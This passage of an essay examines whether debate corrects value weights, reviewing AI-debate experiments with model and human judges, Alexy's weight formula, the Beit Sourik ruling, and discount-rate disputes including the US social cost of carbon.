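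A win also depends on who is arguing. When both debaters wrote at once, o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model defended both sides of every question, so o3 can't have won by getting the better side. The winning arguments also weren't always better by other standards. When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for the model's own answer and one against it, it rated the argument against as clearer, more relevant and better supported more often than not.

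The debaters' influence on the judge seems to have been limited, though. The judge gave 24 verdicts on each question in the simultaneous debates, and on average it chose the same side 84.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior views explain much of this consistency. They may be right, but some of the questions were easy. One asked whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and any sensible judge would give the same verdict all 24 times. The experiment used a single model as judge and no humans, so we can't tell from it whether the judge was sticking to its prior views or judging sensibly.

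### Which model gives way

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, removed the separate judge and let models try to persuade each other. They used the 1,000 posts that had most divided a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. Two models gave their verdicts at the same time. If they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and tried again, for up to four rounds. The models' instructions were to find the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to agree.

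| Pair | Share of verdicts the first model revised | Share of verdicts the second model revised | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 28.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% | 41.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1% | 33.3% | 11.5% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first but later agreed on 290 posts. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict only six times across all 1,000 posts, so they settled on its original verdict in at least 284 of the 290. If argument was correcting mistakes, GPT-4.1 must have been right in almost all of these cases. It seems more likely that GPT-4.1 was less likely to change its verdict, whether or not it was right. In the first round it had also cleared the person telling the story much more often than Gemini had, so its tendency to keep its verdicts tilted the final results in the storyteller's favour.

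The obstinacy depended on the speaking order. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that GPT-4.1 tended to conform to earlier speakers when the models spoke in turn instead of at the same time. A developer could therefore change which model's moral views prevailed by changing only the speaking order.

The models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. Another model labelled the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. The overlap between the two models' values grew by 30% to 60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, and by 6% to 17% in debates that never reached agreement. We can't tell from the transcripts whether one model was convinced by the other's values or gave in and then borrowed the reasons that went with its new verdict, much as the people with the trick clipboard explained opinions they had never held.

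Model judges can change their verdicts without hearing any argument. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four models judged 2,939 posts from the same forum, along with versions that another model had edited without changing the underlying conflict. Trivial edits, such as a different location, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts. This was mostly noise, because the models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of posts when they judged them again. Retelling the story from a neutral point of view, in the first or third person and without the forum's jargon, flipped 24.3%. Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. The models gave the same verdict under three sets of instructions, including one that put the explanation before the verdict, in only 35.7% of cases.

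These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier, but studies of argument still need a baseline like this one. If a quarter of a model's verdicts change when the narrator changes, a debate that changes a quarter of them may have had no more effect than retelling the story. Some of the changes that van Nuenen and Sachdeva count as fragility could also be reasonable, because a first-person story carries hints about the teller that a neutral summary leaves out, and a human judge might take those into account too.

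### What factual debates can and can't tell us

The clearest evidence that argument can correct people comes from questions that have correct answers. In the October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues on claims about science and technology, people became more accurate after reading a debate but not after questioning a single AI adviser. Only 92 of the 507 human judgments came from people who judged a debate alone and then answered the question it was about, and 80 came from people who questioned an adviser.

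| | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Accuracy before and after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Average confidence before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The single adviser changed more minds than the debate did, 34 out of 80 against 23 out of 92, and left people more confident. But its changes went toward the right answer about as often as away from it, while the changes after a debate were mostly toward the right answer. Telling whether people had been corrected or only persuaded required an answer key, because it couldn't be determined from how far they moved or how sure they felt.

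The experiment also included something close to a transfer test, in which another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had learned from a debate about American aviation policy that supersonic airliners existed might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The group got 58.4% right. Carro and colleagues see this as a sign of transfer because it is close to the 57.6% for people who answered the question under debate. But the evidence is thin, since the result was not significantly better than guessing.

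AI judges gained less. When the researchers didn't give them a starting view, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also gave a false belief to some of the copies in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. After discussion, outnumbered copies gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. Since copies of a model share its habits of weighing, a panel of them is a poor safeguard against a biased weight.

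Carro and colleagues warn against assuming that debate would improve people's weights as it improved their factual judgments. They left subjective questions out because a shift in belief there wouldn't necessarily mean better judgment. The mechanism that improves factual judgments may also not carry over to weights. A debater who claims that supersonic airliners never existed has to explain away Concorde as soon as the opponent mentions it. Debaters who disagree over whether safety deserves a weight of 0.52 or 0.48 have no such fact to explain away.

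The researchers picked subjects that most people know little about, so that their judges would hold weak opinions. But many people already have strong feelings about police surveillance, and they may resist good arguments about it as well as bad ones. Debate could therefore be both less useful and less dangerous on such questions.

The factual result should apply to one part of a dispute over weights. When Bob says that the judge has counted a benefit twice, or has ignored the range of the options, his claim is true or false. If people can learn from a debate that Concorde flew, they can probably learn that they have made mistakes like these. Researchers would have to measure whether people then change their weights, and whether they change them in the right direction.

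### An experiment to separate correction from movement

Random assignment can reveal some mistakes in how people weigh safety, even though nobody knows the right weight. If researchers divide a large group of people at random, the two halves should care about safety equally on average. If the halves then report different weights because the researchers asked them in different ways, the difference must be a mistake, whatever the right weight is.

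The experiment could create such a difference on purpose. All the judges would accept the same scores for the three camera options. Before the debate, they would rate the importance of safety and liberty in a practice case. For half of them, the practice options would differ widely on safety, and for the other half only slightly. Von Nitzsch and Weber's result suggests that many judges would ignore how widely the options differ, so the second half would end up with a higher weight per point of safety. Suppose the average weight is 0.50 in the first half and 0.60 in the second. The researchers would tell each judge what weight their answers imply and let them revise it during the rest of the experiment.

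Some judges would then read a debate about the weights. Others would read a one-sided case for safety or for liberty, and a control group would spend the same time thinking alone. If argument corrects weights, the gap should close in the debate group, perhaps to averages of 0.53 and 0.54. A one-sided case for safety might instead shift both averages, to 0.58 and 0.68, without closing the gap or correcting the weights.

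A brilliant advocate could close the gap by bringing both halves to 0.70, even if that weight is wrong. So the researchers should also decide at random which side gets the stronger debater and which side speaks last, since neither affects how much safety matters. If judges finish at 0.56 on average when Alice is the stronger debater and at 0.48 when Bob is, the debate has introduced an error of 0.08. The researchers could compare that directly with the 0.09 it removed by narrowing the first gap from 0.10 to 0.01, and in this example debate would barely be worth having. The debaters should come from different developers, because two copies of one model could share a bias that never shows up as a gap.

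The follow-up would apply the remaining tests. The two sides of the dispute expect different results:

| Measurement | If argument corrects weights | If argument only moves them |
|---|---|---|
| Gap caused by the practice case | closes after a debate, but not after a one-sided speech | stays, or closes equally after both |
| Gap caused by the stronger debater or the last word | small | large |
| Choices about phone records and bag searches | change to match the new weight | stay as they were |
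| Weight several weeks later | mostly keeps the change | drifts back |
| Choice between old and new weight, unlabelled and with reasons for both | usually the new one | either, about equally |

Judges should be allowed to answer with a range, or to say that they can't decide, because requiring a single number would make some of them invent one. A judge who went from accepting anything between 0.40 and 0.70 to accepting only 0.45 to 0.55 might have learned a lot, even though the middle of the range moved only from 0.55 to 0.50.

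The main practical difficulty is the number of judges needed. If judges' weights typically differ from the average by about 0.1, detecting a gap of 0.03 between two groups takes roughly 180 people in each. If only 14% of that gap remained after several months, as happened with the AI systems' effect on opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, detecting it would take about 9,000 in each. A follow-up after one or two weeks is more realistic, although it would miss slower fading.

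Model judges would cost far less than human judges, and a developer who trains on a simulated judge's verdicts needs to know how that judge responds to argument. But models couldn't replace people in the experiment, because the two may respond differently. In the 2026 factual debates, people improved while several of the models got worse, so a debate that closed the gap for one kind of judge might widen it for the other.

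## Whether open argument about weights brings agreement

Judges and economists argued openly about weights long before anyone proposed AI debate. Constitutional judges weigh liberty against safety, and climate economists weigh present against future welfare. Nobody randomly assigned them to hear different arguments, so their record can't isolate the effect of argument. But they publish their reasons, and some of their disputes have lasted decades, so we can see how much disagreement remains once everyone knows the arguments.

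### Alexy's formula

When a government restricts a right, courts in Germany, Israel, Canada and many other countries apply a proportionality test. Judges ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, and whether a milder measure would work equally well. If the measure passes, they ask whether its benefits justify the harm to the right.

Suppose residents challenge option A, cameras everywhere. Preventing crime is a legitimate aim, and nobody disputes that A makes the city safer. The court-order option C is milder, but it scores 60 for safety against A's 80, so it doesn't work equally well. The earlier questions are therefore settled in A's favor, and the case depends on whether the extra safety justifies the loss of liberty.

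The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy thinks this last step has a structure much like that of a logical deduction. Alexy, in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, calls it the Weight Formula:

weight of liberty against safety = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

Terms numbered 1 concern liberty and those numbered 2 concern safety. I₁ is how seriously the cameras interfere with liberty, and I₂ is how seriously safety would suffer without them. W is a value's abstract weight, its importance before anyone looks at the case. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions. Alexy scores I and W as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious), and R as 1, 1/2 or 1/4. Liberty prevails if the result is above 1, and safety if it is below 1.

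Once the facts are settled, both Rs equal 1 and cancel. If liberty and safety also have the same abstract weight, those terms cancel too, and the judge only has to divide one grade by the other. Suppose the court counts a loss of up to 20 points as light, up to 60 as moderate, and anything higher as serious. Compared with no cameras (option B), option A reduces liberty by 70 points, which is serious (4), and giving up A would reduce safety by 50 points, which is moderate (2). The result is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so the court strikes A down. Option C reduces liberty by 30 points, and giving it up would reduce safety by 30 points. Both losses are moderate, so the result is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, a stalemate.

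In a stalemate, the court lets the measure stand because, as *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains, a measure is disproportionate only if the harm to the right outweighs what the measure achieves. So the elected council decides. If it chose C, the court would uphold C, and if it chose B, there would be no cameras to challenge. A judge in an AI debate could follow the same rule only after someone with authority had made a choice. If the council asks for advice before it votes, the judge has no decision to uphold.

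Two sides can be in a stalemate without weighing exactly the same. Choosing the improved court-order option C+, which scores 62 on both values, means losing 28 points of liberty, and giving it up would mean losing 32 points of safety. Both losses are still moderate, so the result is still 1. The formula has only three grades, so it treats many different pairs of losses as ties.

The formula also doesn't determine when a moderate loss becomes serious. If the court counted a loss of 50 points as serious, A would get 4 ÷ 4 = 1 and survive. The choice of numbers for the grades also matters when the abstract weights differ, and the court can't settle that choice with facts about cameras. If liberty has an abstract weight of 2 and safety has 1, a moderate loss of liberty ties with a serious loss of safety, because 2 × 2 = 4 × 1. If the grades were 1, 2 and 3 instead, liberty would win by 4 to 3.

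The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that balancing is irrational and deprives rights of their force. Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, replies that balancing has a rational structure that judges can make explicit. But Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy's balancing*, points out that the judge still decides how important each right is and which principles to balance. Alexy and Peixoto both seem right. A critic of the camera ruling can see that it depends on calling 50 points of safety "moderate", and can attack that grade. But the critic and the court may still disagree about the grade after hearing all the arguments.

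### The barrier at Beit Sourik

Israel's Supreme Court had to weigh security against livelihoods in *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel* (2004). The army had seized land in the West Bank to build a barrier against attacks, and landowners and villagers challenged the seizure orders. The planned route would have cut farmers off from their fields and olive trees. The Council for Peace and Security, a group of retired Israeli officers, proposed a less harmful route. The military commander replied that their route would be less safe.

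On the security question, the judges deferred to the commander. They had no military expertise, and he was responsible for people's safety, so they accepted his view that his own route offered more protection. They didn't defer to him on whether the extra protection was worth its cost to the villagers. They compared the security that Israel would lose on the other route with the harm that the villagers would avoid, and found the loss small and the harm large. HaMoked (2004), in its entry on the case, reports that the court voided the route along 30 of the 40 kilometres in dispute. (HaMoked is an Israeli human rights organisation.)

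This is close to the situation of a judge who accepts all six camera scores. The court's comparison also requires less agreement than Alexy's formula, because nobody has to grade security or liberty as a whole. In the camera debate, anyone who gives safety a weight below 2/3 should prefer C to A, so judges who give it 0.4 and 0.6 could sign the same ruling. The three judges in *Beit Sourik* ruled unanimously without needing to agree on an exact rate of exchange between security and farmland.

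The agreement didn't extend much further. The court rejected the villagers' other argument, that the army had no right to build the barrier on their land at all. Nine days later, the International Court of Justice advised by 14 votes to 1 that building it in occupied territory was illegal. The Israeli court later said the two courts differed mainly because they had different facts before them.

A better test of the method came in 2006, when the Israeli court ruled on *Adalah v. Minister of Interior*. The case concerned a law that stopped many Palestinians from the occupied territories from living in Israel with their Israeli spouses. Aharon Barak, who had written the *Beit Sourik* judgment, again compared two measures. He thought a blanket ban added too little security over individual checks to justify the harm to families. Mishael Cheshin, who had joined him in *Beit Sourik*, disagreed,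 and the court left the law in place by six votes to five. Barak and Cheshin disagreed partly about whether the constitution protected a right to live in Israel with a foreign spouse, but Cheshin also thought the extra security justified the harm to families. So judges who use the same method can still disagree about a hard case, although their written opinions make it easier to see why.

### A line and a rock

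In *Bendix Autolite v. Midwesco* (1988), the United States Supreme Court considered an Ohio law that denied companies from other states the protection of the usual time limit on lawsuits unless they appointed an agent in Ohio and accepted that anyone could sue them there. Most of the justices weighed the burden on trade between states against Ohio's interest in helping its residents sue, and struck the law down.

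Justice Antonin Scalia objected to the weighing because he thought the two interests had no common measure. The court might as well ask, he wrote, "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". According to Judicature (2017), he thought this area of law had no basis in the text of the Constitution and that nobody could apply it predictably. But he also voted to strike the law down, because it openly treated companies from other states worse than local ones. He agreed with the majority about the result but not about whether anyone could weigh the interests.

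One reply is that even lines and rocks can be compared in a sense, since a line from Paris to Moscow is very long for a line and a pebble is very light for a rock. Alexy's grades work in a similar way, since a judge can call one interference serious and another light without measuring them in the same unit. Ruth Chang's point about covering considerations also supports this reply. A court can ask how much each loss matters under the constitution, whereas nobody has a reason to compare a line's length with a rock's weight.

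The reply works best when the grades are far apart. A slight loss of liberty that prevents a massacre is easy to justify, and few people would demand a common unit first. *On Apples and Oranges*, a response to an article by the legal scholar Niels Petersen, describes a "moderate thesis" that reasoned balancing settles some cases but not all. This seems more plausible than Scalia's objection taken as a general claim.

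Calling a loss of liberty and a loss of safety both "serious" doesn't show that they are equally serious. Someone still has to decide how they compare, and the shared label only makes it look as if that has already been done. Scalia's worry about predictability is therefore strongest in close cases. It is weaker against the *Beit Sourik* method, where a judge compares a small loss with a large gain and needs to know only roughly how the two values trade off.

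### What a discount rate contains

A yearly discount rate, like the 5% in the IPCC's 2014 report, makes later benefits count for less. Suppose a city can pay for only one of two programmes. One would save 100 lives now, and the other would save 300 lives in 60 years. Everyone accepts both figures. At a discount rate of d, the later lives count as:

300 ÷ (1 + d)⁶⁰

The later lives count as 100 when the discount rate d is about 1.85%. At 1.4%, they count as 130, so the city should choose the later programme. At 2%, they count as 91, so it should save the 100 people now. A difference of 0.6 percentage points in the rate therefore changes which group the city should save.

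Many governments build the rate from a formula that the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

discount rate = δ + η × g

| Term | Meaning | Value or fact? |
|---|---|---|
| δ, pure time preference | How much less welfare counts each year just because it comes later | Mostly a value |
| η, aversion to inequality | How quickly extra money matters less as people get richer | Mostly a value |
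| g, growth | How fast consumption per person will rise | A fact, though people have to forecast it |

An extra dollar matters half as much to someone who is twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. The second part of the formula, η × g, discounts the future because people will probably be richer then. If they become poorer instead, g is negative and this part makes future benefits count for more.

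Values and facts aren't completely separate here. Some people who believe that all generations matter equally still use a small δ because humanity might die out before the benefit arrives, and that risk is a matter of fact. Others estimate δ and η from how people save, borrow and invest. Letting that behaviour decide how much future generations count is a value judgment, even though these people would say they are only measuring values, not choosing them.

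Separating the terms can also change the answer to the question about lives. Future people may get less from an extra dollar because they are richer, but wealth doesn't make their deaths matter less. If the debaters agree on this, only δ should count. The city should then save 100 people now only if δ is above 1.85%, which is much higher than most people who work on the subject would choose. Anyone who objects that the city could invest the money today and use the returns to save even more people later is proposing a third option, and would have to show that the city could carry it out.

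### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute about these terms began with a 2006 report to the British government by the economist Nicholas Stern. He called for large and early cuts in emissions. He thought people born later should count equally, and set δ at 0.1% only to allow for the risk of extinction. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%.

William Nordhaus, an economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, based his discount rate on the returns people actually earn on investments. If cutting emissions returns less than other investments do, he argued, society could leave its descendants better off by making those other investments first. His long-term rate was 4.5%. Climate damage worth $1 million in a century counts as about $249,000 today at Stern's rate but $12,300 at Nordhaus's. He therefore recommended much slower cuts.

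The formula made it easier to see that much of this disagreement came from the discount rate, so more measurements of the climate wouldn't have settled it. But Stern treated the rate mainly as a matter of ethics, while Nordhaus wanted it to match the market, so they would have had trouble even agreeing on which terms of the formula a judge should treat as settled facts.

### What the experts recommend

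For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on discounting. They asked for a discount rate for public projects whose effects last more than a century, and a value for each term of the Ramsey formula. Of the 627 people they contacted in 2014, 197 took part and 185 gave numbers.

The experts recommended rates from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2% and an average of 2.27%. About two thirds chose a rate between 1% and 3%. They agreed more when they could give a range of acceptable rates. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of them, Stern's 1.4% to 58%, and Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%. But some experts' lowest acceptable rate was above other experts' highest, so no rate suited everyone.

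The experts agreed less about the reasons. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, and 38% chose 0.1% or less, as Stern did. But the median was 0.5%, the average was 1.1%, and the highest was 8%. Estimates of η ranged from 0 to 5. The experts also disagreed about a factual question, with growth forecasts ranging from −2% to 5% a year.

Drupp and colleagues also asked how far governments should rely on justice towards future generations and how far on expected returns from investments. Most experts (80%) thought both mattered. Those who gave more weight to justice tended to recommend lower rates. The pattern implies that someone who relied only on justice would recommend a rate about two percentage points lower than someone who relied only on returns, which is enough to change the answer in the case of the 100 and 300 lives.

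Surprisingly, the agreement on 2% didn't come from the formula. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own numbers into it, the median result was 3%, and only 36 experts had recommended the same rate that their numbers implied. Many explained that the simple formula leaves too much out. For example, it ignores uncertainty about growth, which is a reason to be more careful about the future. A common correction for this uncertainty subtracts:

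0.5 × η × (η + 1) × σ²

Here σ measures how much growth varies from year to year. If η is 1 and σ is 3.6%, the correction lowers the rate by only about 0.13 percentage points, so ordinary variation in growth can't explain most of the gap. Other experts said nature will become scarcer and more valuable, or that the money could earn more elsewhere. The experts reached similar rates partly by departing from the formula in different ways.

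Two surveys of economists don't show whether decades of argument changed anyone's mind, because they asked different groups different questions. Martin Weitzman's survey, published in 2001, asked more than 2,000 economists from across the profession what interest rate to use for judging climate policy. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3%. In the other survey, which asked experts, those in Europe recommended 1.91% on average, compared with 2.60% for those elsewhere, although they could all read the same arguments.

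### The same rate for different reasons

The survey also left open whether economists were the right people to ask, since they have no special training in ethics. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting. They found only 46, of whom 29 replied in 2016 and 2017. Of those, 15 gave any numerical answers, and some questions got only ten answers.

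| | Economists' median | Philosophers' median |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Aversion to inequality (η) | 1 | 1.25 |
| How much the rate should depend on justice | 70% | 80% |

The average recommended rate was 2.27% in both groups, and all but one of the 11 philosophers who gave a range accepted 2%. The philosophers preferred lower values of δ, which makes the future count for more. But their median for η was higher, and because most people expect growth, this makes the future count for less. At 1.7% growth, which was the economists' average forecast, the two differences cancel out exactly:

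- economists: 0.5 + 1 × 1.7 = 2.2%
- philosophers: 0.075 + 1.25 × 1.7 = 2.2%

Nesje and colleagues put the medians into DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. The philosophers' medians gave a carbon price of $219 a ton in 2020, and the economists' gave $227. In both cases the best policy kept warming to about 1.4°C by the end of the century. Economists and philosophers could therefore support almost the same policy without agreeing on why the future should count for less.

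This kind of agreement depends on the facts staying the same. One philosopher thought growth might fall as low as −2%, and at that level the philosophers' medians give a rate of about −2.4% and the economists' give −1.5%. The agreement also depends on the question being asked. If only pure time preference should count when lives are at stake, the 300 people in 60 years count as about 222 on the economists' median and 287 on the philosophers', so both groups should choose the later programme. But at the 2% rate that both groups largely accept, the city should save the 100 people now. Debaters who agreed only on the final rate might miss this conflict. They would probably find it if they had to defend each term.

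The evidence for agreement is also weaker than it looks. A survey with 11 philosophers could easily miss a real difference in the recommended discount rate. The philosophers who refused to give numbers may have disagreed most with the whole approach. Some preferred to discuss the rights of future generations or the duties of people alive now, which a discount rate can't easily represent. One economist suggested showing policymakers a set of possible futures and letting them choose, much as supporters of a map of weightings propose.

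The way Nesje and colleagues combined the answers mattered more than the difference between the disciplines. No philosopher held both of the median values that they put into DICE. They also ran the model separately for each expert and took the median of the resulting policies. The carbon price then roughly halved, to $112 for the philosophers and $130 for the economists, and warming reached 1.8°C, although nobody's values had changed. A developer who combines the weights of several debate judges would face the same choice of method.

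### The American price of carbon

The discount rate has a large effect on the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published new ones in 2023, which *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists for three starting rates:

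| Year of emission | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $120 | $190 | $340 |
| 2025 | $130 | $210 | $360 |

Suppose a rule would have cut emissions in 2020 at a cost of $150 a ton. The rule would have been worth its cost at a discount rate of 2% but not at 2.5%. The agency could have reversed the answer without changing any estimate of the damage from heat or floods.

The central figure of $190 was more than three times the government's earlier estimate of $51 (EPA 2024). The lower discount rate explains part of the rise, but the agency had also updated its studies of climate damage. The White House budget office endorsed a 2% rate in November 2023, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University. So the official rate matched what most of the surveyed experts could accept. But the EPA had estimated δ and η from economic data without making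 an ethical case for them. Nesje and colleagues found that few experts in either group supported relying on data alone.

This agreement among experts didn't protect the policy. In a January 2025 executive order, President Trump criticised the calculation and disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the earlier estimates. That May, Jeffrey Clark, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, announced in a memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), that the government would no longer maintain a uniform estimate. He told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law required, and not to put a dollar value on the harm even when they had to count emissions. He expected the exceptions to be "few to none".

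Clark's reason was that the estimates were too uncertain. He listed eight sources of uncertainty, from whether human emissions were changing the climate at all to the choice of discount rate. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped develop the social cost of carbon, told Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. Greenstone had a point about the first item on Clark's list, since the evidence that emissions warm the climate is overwhelming. But the discount rate is not purely factual, and calling it a fact makes it harder to explain why reasonable people choose different rates.

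The EPA soon applied the new approach. In June 2025 it proposed repealing limits on carbon pollution from power plants. Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* that the agency's analysis put no dollar value on the extra climate damage. On 18 February 2026 the agency finalised its repeal of greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. The agency estimated savings of more than $1.3 trillion but didn't estimate the costs to public health or the environment, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026).

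The administration also disputed the climate science and what the law allowed, so the parties hadn't accepted the facts. This case therefore doesn't prove that arguing about weights achieves nothing. Economists could agree on a range of discount rates partly because they shared a view of the damage and were willing to put a price on it. Anyone who rejects pricing the damage may not care whether the rate is 1.5% or 2.5%.

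Leaving the damage out of the total is still a choice of weights, though. A reader who compares $1.3 trillion in savings with a blank space will probably treat the missing cost as zero. The total is then the same as if the agency had used a discount rate so high that future damage hardly counted, but nobody has had to defend that rate.
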